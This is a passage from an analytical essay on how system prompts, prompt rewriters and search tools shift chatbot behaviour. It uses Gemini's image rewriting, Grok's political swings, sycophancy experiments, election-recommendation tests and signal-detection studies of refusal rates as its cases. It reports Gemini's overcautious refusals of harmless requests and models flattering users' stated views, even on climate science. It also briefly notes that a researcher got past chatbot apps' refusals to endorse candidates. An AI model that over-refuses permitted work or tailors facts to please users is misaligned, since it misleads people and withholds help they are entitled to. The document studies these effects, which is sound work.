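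Google announced on 28 August that Gemini would again generate images of people. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) confirms the date. Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear product principles. It had also replaced the Imagen 2 model with Imagen 3, so comparing the pictures of February with those of August cannot separate the effect of better rules from that of a better model.

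### What is known about the system

Google has confirmed that Imagen 2 generated the images and that it had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people, but it did not explain what it had tuned. NPR reported this as "fine-tuned", which suggests training, but "tuned" can also refer to changes to instructions, as when OpenAI used "tuning" for edits to DALL-E 3's system prompt.

*Google's Culture of Fear*, by Solana, gives the fullest description of Gemini's rewriting, based on what unnamed employees said. In their account, Gemini sent each picture request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it for the image model. A request for an auto mechanic would become several requests, each for a mechanic of a stated ethnicity and sometimes a stated gender. Google had trained the smaller model by attaching an adapter, the small set of extra numbers described earlier, and using examples that a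 third model had written following a diversity policy several pages long.

Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and his sources are anonymous. Still, the design he describes is specific and technically ordinary, and it resembles what OpenAI had published about DALL-E 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) also suggested that Gemini rewrote prompts, but only by analogy with OpenAI. According to The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think the Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse*, Gemini generated a reply saying that it had added words such as "diverse" and "South Asian" to a user's request for a leprechaun. That reply is weak evidence, as is Grok's supposed copy of its own instructions.

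Prompt rewriting is the most likely explanation, but Google has not confirmed it. If Solana's sources are right, the "tuning" changed the weights of a small helper model, and Imagen 2 generated images from that model's prompts.

### One request under two rules

Suppose a user asks for "a German soldier in 1943" and the rewriter's rule is to specify a variety of ethnicities and genders whenever a picture will show people. The rewriter turns the request into four, perhaps for a Black man, an Asian woman, a white man and a South Asian man, each in German uniform in 1943. The image model competently draws what each request specifies, so the historical error comes from the rewriter.

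An exception could tell the rewriter to leave requests about historical settings unchanged. The rewriter would have to classify this request as historical because it mentions "1943". If it did, the image model would receive the original wording and draw on what it learned from pictures of German soldiers in that war. The same reliance on training pictures that caused trouble with "a doctor" would be useful here.

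The exception fixes the soldier but not everything else.

| Request | Rule for all pictures of people | Same rule with a historical exception |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | Varied doctors, as intended | Varied doctors, as intended |
| A German soldier in 1943 | Varied soldiers, historically false | Request unchanged |
| A pope | Varied popes, including women | Depends on whether the rewriter treats "a pope" as historical |
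| A white veterinarian with a dog | Varied vets, against the user's request | Varied vets, against the user's request |
| A street scene in Tokyo | An implausible mix for the city | An implausible mix for the city |

Raghavan's description of the intended behaviour covers these cases, since he wanted accurate pictures when a user named a type of person or asked for a particular cultural or historical context. That requires at least three exceptions, and the rewriter needs enough information about subjects such as popes and Tokyo to apply them. Grok's instructions had a similar fault in May 2025, when an instruction with too broad a condition led Grok to mention South Africa in replies about baseball.

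Users could not easily add the missing exception in the prompt, either. Quartz reported that one person asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and got a female ruler and men of several races. A rule that applies whenever a picture shows people would still apply when the prompt includes the words "historically accurate".

### Measuring the cost in accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such additions reduced accuracy. Google had switched off the feature in Gemini, so the study used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an image model from Stability AI.

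The team assembled 756 cases, each a group of people who took part in a real historical event. A language model proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders had been involved. Two people checked a sample of 130 cases and found about 93 per cent of the labels correct. The team asked each image model to show the faces of representative members of the group, first with a plain prompt and then with one of two phrases added. One phrase asked for people from diverse groups, and the other asked the model to consider that anyone could fill the role, whatever their race or gender. Software sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups, which the team compared with the historical labels.

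These are DALL-E 3's results for race. The last column converts the paper's percentages into numbers of groups.

| Request | Correct on which of the seven groups were present | Groups shown beyond the historical number, per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With "diverse groups" phrase | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| With "anyone could" phrase | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse groups" plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
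| "Anyone could" plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Either phrase lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, or a little over half a group per picture. Tossing a coin for each group would score 50 per cent on average, so DALL-E 3 was not very accurate even without the phrases. Some of the apparent error may come from the software that classified the faces, and OpenAI's own rewriting may have affected even the plain requests. The difference between the rows is more reliable than any single figure, because the image model stayed the same and only the words changed.

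The paper's headline figure, a 182 per cent rise in divergence from the historical level of diversity, is less reliable. It averages DALL-E 3's rises of 50 to 63 per cent for race and over 300 per cent for gender. One row of the gender results is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race fell by three to five points, less than DALL-E 3's. Perhaps it followed the added phrase less closely, since OpenAI had built DALL-E 3 to follow captions more faithfully than its predecessor. If so, making a model better at following instructions also makes bad instructions more harmful.

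The trade-off could be avoided. Wan and colleagues had a language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and add instructions to the prompt about who had taken part. With these additions, DALL-E 3 was more accurate than it had been with the plain request, even though the diversity phrase was still there. Telling the language model to think step by step helped less. In some cases it correctly worked out that only men had been involved but, without an instruction to follow the history, still planned to include women because the diversity phrase told it to.

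Google's later image models can do some of this themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from August 2025, handles text and images in one step (Schmid, Kilpatrick and Fortin, 2025, *How to prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Generation for the best results*). Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, reasons before generating an image and can use Google Search, according to Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)*. These features should help them recognise requests that need an exception, but Google's descriptions don't include figures on how often the models do so.

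### Intention in place of an earlier version

Gemini had been generating images of people for only three weeks, and the fault may have been there from the first day. Its images, unlike Grok's replies, therefore have to be judged against what the developer wanted rather than against earlier output.

Most of the evidence of what Google intended comes from statements its executives made after the pictures had spread. They had an obvious reason to call the result unintended, but the claim is believable because Google had nothing to gain from a new product that generated pictures of Black Nazis. Hassabis called the variety of people a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024). Quartz reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed "not thorough testing".

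Solana's sources told him that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch and knew that it made even harmless results worse. If that is true, Google released a product with a fault it knew about, but this does not mean Google intended the fault. It may also have had little idea how often users would run into it.

A direct test would be to give Imagen 2 the same requests with the diversity tuning on and off. Google could have done this, but Raghavan reported no such comparison. The evidence that the tuning was to blame is therefore Google's statement and how well that explanation fits the pictures.

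### Ideology or a badly scoped correction

Critics thought the pictures revealed Google's politics. The New York Times column called "woke A.I." a technical description rather than an insult. A former Google researcher told The Free Press that the model reflected the people who had trained it (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024). The Office of Senator Lummis asked Google whether it would put factual accuracy above ideological viewpoints when it trained and fine-tuned its models, and a 2025 US executive order cites images like these.

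Critics also pointed to Gemini's written answers. Gemini would write an argument for having no children but not for having a large family, and when asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it answered that it was hard to say. Brin said that Google did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it. But the written answers came from the chatbot, not from Imagen 2, so they are better evidence of a general political lean than of what went wrong with the images of soldiers.

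Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, rejected the idea that concern for ethics had caused the problem. Writing in Time, she blamed Google's "inexpert strategy". She thought the company had not applied AI ethics with enough expertise, which would include working out when a user wants variety and when they want historical accuracy. Baum and Villasenor report that Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, which supports her view because it means the mistake did not require Google's particular culture.

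Some critics held views close to Google's stated position. In Stratechery, the technology analyst Ben Thompson accepted the case for diversity in imaginary scenes but objected to it in pictures of history. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, made nearly the same distinction when he promised to keep showing a variety of people for open-ended requests and to adjust the tuning for historical ones.

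The pictures of soldiers are much easier to explain as the result of a badly scoped rule than as propaganda, since they offended people across the political spectrum. But the team's values may still have shaped the mistake. One of Solana's sources estimated that the team spent half its engineering hours on diversity. A team that worries mainly about showing too little variety will test for that, and may not think to check whether its model shows too much.

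Poor scoping explains the refusals less well. Users reported that Gemini refused requests for images of groups specified as white while accepting the same requests for other races. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group. General overcaution would explain why it refused some requests that mentioned race, but not why "white" was more likely to trigger a refusal than "Black".

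## How far answers move when the instructions change

The screenshots that embarrassed xAI and Google spread because they were extreme. One Grok reply called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. It shows that Grok could give such an answer, but not how often it did so or how it would have answered in May. Finding out requires asking the system a fixed list of questions before and after the change, and repeating them often enough to average out the variation between runs.

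### Two ways to compare

A *same-model comparison* keeps the weights fixed and varies only the configuration. In the simplest kind, a researcher asks one model the same question under two different system prompts. If the answers differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the configuration caused the difference. Fixed weights also keep the model's capability unchanged, so one good test can support the first three steps of the argument.

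A *release comparison* tests two versions of a product, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. It measures what users experience when a company updates its chatbot, and it is often the best test outsiders can run. However, the company may have changed the weights, the instructions and the filters between versions, so the test can show that behaviour changed but not why. It also does not show whether capability stayed the same.

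Suppose guests find a hotel's front desk ruder in July than in May. If the receptionist is the same but has a new staff handbook, the handbook is probably the cause. If the hotel has also replaced the receptionist, the guests can't tell whether the change comes from the handbook or the new receptionist.

Testers can find it hard to know which kind of comparison they have made, because a company can update a model without changing its name or add instructions that testers never see.

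### Grok's old prompts, replayed

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of this sort. Its reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. According to The Decoder, each time they put a different system prompt before the questions, chosen from those xAI had used on various dates. New England Public Media (2025) mentions thousands of answers. With only 41 questions and a limited number of prompts, the reporters must have asked each question many times.

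Under the 11 July prompt, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times that FlowingData reproduces. That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, so only a few did not move.

Some individual answers changed a great deal. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's account of the test. The third comes from New England Public Media and concerns a question a user asked Grok on X.

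| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May: could not say "without neutral statistics" | 6 July: the left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two, and the earlier idea is "subjective fluff" |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | "Misinformation and disinformation" | "Low fertility rates" |

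On political violence, Grok went from declining to answer to taking a side in July. Between those two answers, in June, it annoyed Musk by replying that right-wing violence was deadlier. That reply came from the public account in the middle of a thread, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two, but it suggests that the July answer reflected more than a loss of caution.

The gender answers probably exaggerate the trend. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic replies of early July moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. xAI had removed the line on politically incorrect claims from Grok's prompt on 8 July. If Grok answered "potentially infinite" under the prompt without that line, that answer dates from an unusually left-leaning few days, and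 comparing the later answer with one from May might have shown a smaller change.

Grok's answer on threats to civilisation changed after Musk complained about it and promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer matched one of his own concerns. The speed of the change suggests that xAI edited the prompt, but this happened in the live product, and xAI could have altered something else that night.

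#### Why a third went left

The number of answers that moved right is weak evidence of a rightward push. If each of the 35 or so answers that moved had gone left or right at random, there would still be about a one in six chance of 21 or more going right. The count also gives an answer that barely shifted the same weight as one that reversed. The split by subject is more informative, because random movement would be unlikely to shift answers on the economy one way and answers on abortion the other.

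Musk blames Grok's left-leaning answers on its training data. TechCentral quotes his complaint that Grok had been trained on the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense". That could explain why Grok's answers on social issues started on the left, and why a sentence or two in a prompt didn't change that. It can't easily explain why they moved further left under prompts that xAI was revising because Musk found the answers too progressive. The Decoder obscures this shift when it writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics. The Times wrote that those answers "had moved", and heise online reports that the gap between subjects grew.

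The wording of the instructions may be a better explanation. Grok was told to distrust the mainstream media, think independently and not shy away from politically incorrect claims. None of these instructions named a party or a policy, so what they implied about issues such as taxes or abortion had to come from Grok's training. A general suspicion of authority, applied consistently, leads to views close to libertarianism, which is conservative about government and the economy and often liberal about private life. That is roughly the pattern the Times found. This explanation is only a guess, but adding the instructions to a neutral prompt one at a time would test it.

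xAI could move most of Grok's political answers with a few general sentences, but it could not choose the direction of each. It could have dictated an answer on abortion with a specific instruction, but doing so for every subject that might draw complaints would require a very long prompt, and the added instructions might interact. Fine-tuning may give more control, so the third of answers that moved left shows a limit of short, general prompts rather than of everything a developer can do late in the process. Unwanted movement counts as much as wanted movement for step 1 of the argument.

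The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, which it called "Unprompted Grok". This version answered the same questions much more neutrally, much as ChatGPT and Gemini did. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The instructions do seem to have caused the slant, but the answers that moved left don't fit well with the claim that it was deliberate.

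#### Was it one model throughout?

These results compare the same model under different instructions only if the reporters sent every prompt to the same version of Grok. The Decoder's description suggests they did, since it says they recreated old behaviour by swapping prompts. heise online says they asked Grok the questions repeatedly, which could also mean they tested whichever version was running at the time. Neither outlet names the version, nor does FlowingData.

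Which model the Times' reporters used matters because xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Grok 3 remained available through the API into 2026, so they could have used either. If they used the latest model on each date, the gender answers of 8 and 11 July come from different models, and the comparison is partly between those models. This is less of a problem for the answers on political violence, because both dates fall before Grok 4's release, although Musk had announced an improvement to Grok on 4 July. It is also unclear which model "Unprompted Grok" was. The most natural reading is still that one model gave all the answers. If so, the Times' test is the best public evidence that xAI's prompts alone changed Grok's politics.

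The Times's test, however, covered only direct questions. It gave the model no hostile thread to match, and a replay of xAI's official prompts would not have included the old lines the company said it had accidentally restored on 7 July. The Times therefore measured how Grok's answers gradually shifted, and its results can't establish what caused the praise of Hitler.

### Whom a chatbot answers

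The 41 questions were asked without specifying a user, whereas an experiment by Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, used scripted users and varied their views. In each of its 7,500 conversations, the user revealed a view while chatting about a topic for several turns, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for an answer. The scripts were identical apart from the user's views, and there were fifty conversations for each combination of system, topic and view.

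The systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4, an open Google model separate from Gemini. GPT-5.5 and Claude also served as judges, sorting the answers into refusals and positions and scoring each position from 0 to 10. They agreed on the sorting in 94 per cent of cases, and Timoneda's main results hold under either judge alone. Answers that set out both sides but declined to choose counted as refusals, so many refusals were polite and informative.

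Within each system, this is close to a same-model comparison, because the developer's settings stay fixed while what the user has said changes. Some effects are large. GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93 per cent of its answers. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, those positions averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in about a third of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else.

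Answers could change even on a question of fact. When a user who had revealed nothing about themselves asked about climate change, Grok scored 9.6 on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, but its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.8. Four of the other systems barely changed their answers on that subject. All six systems condemned Nazism to every user, including one who had expressed mild sympathy for the period.

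On pineapple pizza, the harmless control topic, Grok moved furthest towards the user's taste, with a gap of more than eight points out of ten between its answers to someone who hated it and someone who loved it. The control results are a little less clear than in Timoneda's summary. Mistral declined more than half the time even on pizza, so its result is based on 52 answers, and Claude's replies to users who disliked pineapple averaged 4.5, which is lukewarm agreement at best. Still, Gemma took a position in roughly three-quarters of its answers on pizza and in none on abortion, a difference that is very hard to explain by inability.

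#### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and kept the transcripts, which can be compared with Grok 4.3's answers from July. If a refusal counts as a 5, the midpoint of the scale, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. An auditor who looked only at these averages would report little change.

| User's stated view | Grok 3: share of answers taking a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: share of answers taking a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
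|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

Grok 3 seldom took a position, but when it did, it gave strongly liberal and moderately conservative users the answers they presumably wanted. Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users an answer slightly more restrictive than the middle position. It also took a position far more often with conservatives, and its answers to them were still conservative.

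An invented example with ten users, five liberal and five conservative, shows how the average hides this. The old version of a chatbot gives one liberal an answer scored 9 and one conservative an answer scored 1. It refuses the other eight, and each refusal counts as 5, so the average is 5.0. The new version gives one conservative a 1 and refuses everyone else, so the average is 4.6. The average has moved by less than half a point, about as much as Grok's did, even though liberals can no longer get an agreeable answer and one conservative still can.

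Leaving out the refusals has the opposite problem. In the invented case, a single missing answer then lowers the average from 5 to 1. Grok's real average, calculated from Timoneda's figures for positions only, falls from 5.7 to 3.6. This apparently large shift to the right rests on 100 of 750 answers from Grok 3 and 150 of 750 from Grok 4.3, and part of the fall comes from Grok 4.3 answering more conservatively. The table is better than either average, but some of its figures are based on very few answers. Grok 3's position for strongly conservative users, for instance, comes from two.

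The table also complicates Timoneda's account that Grok stopped accommodating liberals but kept accommodating conservatives. Grok 4.3 gave moderate conservatives a position much more often than Grok 3 did, but a milder one (3.6 compared with 1.9), so it accommodated them more often but less strongly. The drop in accommodation of liberals is clearer, because the average for strongly liberal users fell by almost five points, based on 34 answers before and 44 after.

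This result compares two releases, and Timoneda acknowledges its limits. xAI may have intended the change, or it may have been a side effect of training Grok 4.3 for another purpose. Nobody can now settle this by giving Grok 3 the newer model's instructions, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3. The result supports step 1 of the argument but not steps 2 and 3, which concern capability and cause.

### Forced to choose a candidate

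Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol how to vote in nearly 500 races. The question ended "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. Antipov points out in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (2026) that these percentages count only the answers that named a Republican or a Democrat.

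The models agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of races, a figure that news reports emphasised. This follows almost automatically from the other two figures, since models with those habits would agree in about a tenth of races if they chose independently. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, whereas Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, about two-thirds. Grok's preference was more flexible than GPT's, and Grok was also more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican candidate was involved in a scandal.

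Grok and GPT differ in training, instructions and search tools, so comparing them is neither a same-model comparison nor a release comparison, and the gap between 92 and 97 can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Parikh later ran a smaller test, at TechCrunch's request, that comes much closer to one of those comparisons. He turned off internet search, gave each model the candidates' names and repeated the question for 30 races.

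Without search, GPT hardly changed. It picked the Democrat in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. With search on, Grok's results had included X in 41 per cent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. GPT had relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The headline summary of Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* (2026) attributes the slant of language models to their choice of sources and topics. That explanation fits Grok but not GPT, which kept its slant without any sources.

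Parikh's conclusion about Grok probably goes too far. A model that refuses to state a preference 27 times out of 30 may still favour one side, as Timoneda's results on abortion illustrate. Grok also chose its own search terms, looking up candidates' positions on immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT looked up health care and abortion. Parikh himself suspects that both models were searching for reasons to justify a leaning they already had. If so, search may have made Grok more willing to answer, while something else determined which side it chose. Thirty races are too few to tell, and supplying the candidates' names was a second change to the test.

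Whatever supplied the direction, it need not have been the weights. Each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could neither read nor remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". Some of that text may be no more than a description of the search tool, which a model usually has to read before it can use one, and then turning off search would have removed it too. (How outsiders can detect unannounced instructions is a subject for later.)

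In a study of a Japanese election, Miyazaki and Hall gave models from OpenAI, Google and xAI the profiles of invented voters and asked which of eleven parties to support, collecting 36,300 observations. One of the models was a version of Grok 4.1 Fast that could search only the web. Stanford APARC reports that adding search of X amplified the recommendations of left-leaning parties, whereas American experience would suggest a shift to the right. The same tool can therefore pull answers in opposite directions in different countries, depending on what people there have posted. Turning on X search is a deployment-level choice, but a developer who makes it isn't necessarily choosing a political direction.

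### OpenAI's objection

Both companies' consumer apps declined to answer Convovo's question. OpenAI's spokesperson focused on this, saying that the test used a developer interface with a prompt demanding a recommendation, and that "the API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The same objection applies to the Times' test of Grok and to Timoneda's figures for GPT, Claude and Grok, because they also came through APIs.

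Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) calls the objection incomplete rather than wrong, because Parikh later got round the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received much the same recommendations. This suggests that the preference was also present in the apps but hidden by their refusals. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary users see, since few of them will try to trick a chatbot into endorsing a Senate candidate.

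Preliminary results from the last days of the campaign favour OpenAI on this point. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a field test in which 160 people in five states put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised, but by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

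So a forced choice greatly overstates how partisan ChatGPT is in normal use. But OpenAI's objection also supports the argument that deployment choices affect answers. If the app and the API run the same model, then whatever OpenAI has added around it is enough to turn a near-certain endorsement of the Democrat into a refusal to endorse anyone. OpenAI has not said that the weights are identical, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

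## Whether capability stayed the same

The tests of Grok's political answers are mostly evidence about step 1 of the argument, that outputs changed a great deal. Steps 2 and 3, that capability stayed the same and that deployment-level choices caused the change, depend on what each company did and did not change.

| Episode | What changed | What stayed constant | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | One instruction in the system prompt | The model, as far as anyone has said | xAI |
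| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions, added by a code update | The underlying model | xAI |
| Gemini, February 2024 | "Tuning" of an unstated kind, and growing caution | The image model's name, Imagen 2 | Google |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4.3, 2026 | The release: possibly weights, instructions and filters | The test script and the judge | Timoneda |

The two Grok episodes of 2025 are the easiest to assess, because a model with unchanged weights keeps its capability, and no benchmark is needed to confirm this. The evidence that only the instructions changed is xAI's own account and how quickly the replies started and stopped. xAI called the July fault "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

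Google has made no such claim about Gemini. Raghavan wrote that "the model" had become more cautious over time, which, read literally, means the model itself changed. The cause of the change between the two Grok releases is unknown.

Neither xAI nor Google published benchmark scores from before and after the change with its explanation. The closest source for Grok is xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), but it describes the model that xAI released the day after the July replies, so it has no scores from before the change. Its results also suggest that comparing scores might have settled little, because the setup around a model can apparently affect them. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent on a virology test through the API and 71 per cent in the consumer product, although the card treats both as the same model. On a test of biological protocols, the API version scored slightly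 higher, at 47 per cent to 44.

Step 3 has a different difficulty. Willison at first guessed that lines in the published prompt had caused the July replies, then added an objection from Ian Bicking, who found it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt when other models can't be pushed into racism and Nazism. Bicking may well be right that Grok was unusually easy to push, in which case the same lines might have had little effect on another company's chatbot. But whatever made Grok easy to push was already there in the days before 8 July, when its replies were ordinary, so it doesn't explain why they changed.

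### Separating ability from readiness to refuse

A benchmark score reflects both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Researchers can separate the two for one ability, telling harmful requests from harmless ones, by using *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception. Suppose someone is listening for a faint tone. As *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains, a more lenient standard for saying "yes" raises both correct reports and false alarms, and a stricter one lowers both. Sharper hearing would raise correct reports without raising false alarms.

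For a chatbot, the signal is an unsafe request and the response is a refusal. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of unsafe requests that the chatbot refuses. The false-alarm rate, *FA*, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Safe requests give varying amounts of evidence, which form a bell curve, and unsafe requests form a second curve of the same width, further along the scale. Two formulas then recover the model's *discriminability* (d') and its *response criterion* (c):

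d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines d' as the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and c as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If the safe curve is centred at 0 and the threshold is at *t*, the false alarms are the part of the safe curve above *t*, so z(FA) = −*t*. The unsafe curve is centred at d', so z(H) = d' − *t*. The formula for d' subtracts z(FA) from z(H), which leaves d'. The formula for c adds them, halves the sum and reverses its sign, which leaves *t* − d'/2, the threshold's distance above the midpoint. A chatbot with a lower c therefore refuses more readily.

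In this example, one model runs under two system prompts, A and B, with 200 unsafe and 200 safe requests. The last row adds a different model for comparison.

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 180 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Prompt B | 140 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.055 | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| A more discerning model | 180 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.055 | 2.88 | 0.16 |

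For prompt A, z(H) is 1.28 and z(FA) is −0.84. Their difference is 2.12, and the criterion, which is half their sum with the sign reversed, is −0.22. For prompt B, the values are 0.52 and −1.60, which give the same difference but a criterion of 0.54. Users would find the chatbot fussy under A and lax under B, although it tells the two kinds of request apart equally well under both.

Counting correct decisions would hide this, because the model gets 340 of 400 requests right under A and 329 under B, and a tester might wrongly conclude that B had made it slightly worse at recognising harm. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that the remedy also depends on which quantity has moved. A company can correct a bad criterion with a new instruction, but poor discriminability probably calls for a better model.

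Screenshots of Gemini refusing requests for harmless pictures show that false alarms were common. Google's complaint that the model had become too cautious suggests a lower criterion for refusing, but worse discriminability could equally have caused the false alarms. Telling which was responsible would also require the hit rate, the share of harmful requests that Gemini refused, and people rarely post screenshots of correct refusals.

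### What system prompts move

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It used 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Within each family, some prompts were vague ("Be safety-first when responding"), some gave explicit conditions, and some also included instructions for unclear cases. Thirteen models answered the same requests under each prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. Another model labelled the responses without access to the requests or the prompts.

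The figures below are partial eta squared, a measure of effect size. It is the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d') | Effect on criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Prompt family explained far more of the variation in criterion (c, where a lower value means a model refuses more readily) than in discriminability (d', how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones). The effect of clarity on discriminability was too small to distinguish from chance. On average, c was 0.30 when the prompt put refusing first and 0.55 when it put answering first, and all 13 models showed a difference in the same direction. The shift is smaller than the effect sizes may suggest. At the study's average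 d' of about 2.4, a model would refuse about 81 per cent of unsafe requests with refusing first and 74 per cent with answering first, and about 7 and 4 per cent of safe ones.

The prompts had some effect on discriminability, which averaged 2.46 under the answering prompts, 2.28 under the clarifying ones and 2.25 under the evidence ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts a clarifying question as a non-refusal. A model that treats a request as suspicious and asks about its purpose therefore scores a miss, and the clarifying and evidence prompts both encourage such questions.

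The choice of model had the largest effect on both readiness to refuse and discriminability. Training seems to give each model a default criterion for refusing, which a system prompt then shifts slightly. This supports Bicking's point that an instruction's effect depends on the model.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost, and the 28 that all 13 models had in common included just eight unsafe ones. The result doesn't depend on these three models, because the gap was wider among the ten that received all 850 requests, with 0.360 for criterion and 0.063 for discriminability. The labels are another weakness. One human rater agreed with them on 72 of 105 responses, although agreement was higher for refusals, at 18 of 21. The study also measures only one narrow ability, recognising harmful requests, and infers it from refusals,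 but a model might recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway. The study did not test how a prompt affects a model's arithmetic or its knowledge of history.

xAI makes a bolder claim for prompts. According to its model card, putting a refusal policy in the system prompt let Grok 4 reason about the policy and become "more precise when refusing", which would be a rise in d'. But the card gives only the hit rate. Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, and a chatbot that refused everything would do at least as well. xAI may still be right. Gupta and Tanwisuth set the frontier models to low reasoning effort and turned off the thinking mode of one of the others, so their study is a poor test of an improvement that depends on reasoning.

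The same method can make a release comparison more informative. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, decline the tasks they should. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, d' barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more inclined to act but about as good at telling the tasks apart. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both rose, d' from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47. A new release can therefore change a model's inclination with or without changing its ability. Nobody can run this test on xAI's two releases because Grok 3 has been withdrawn.

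### If accuracy is an ability

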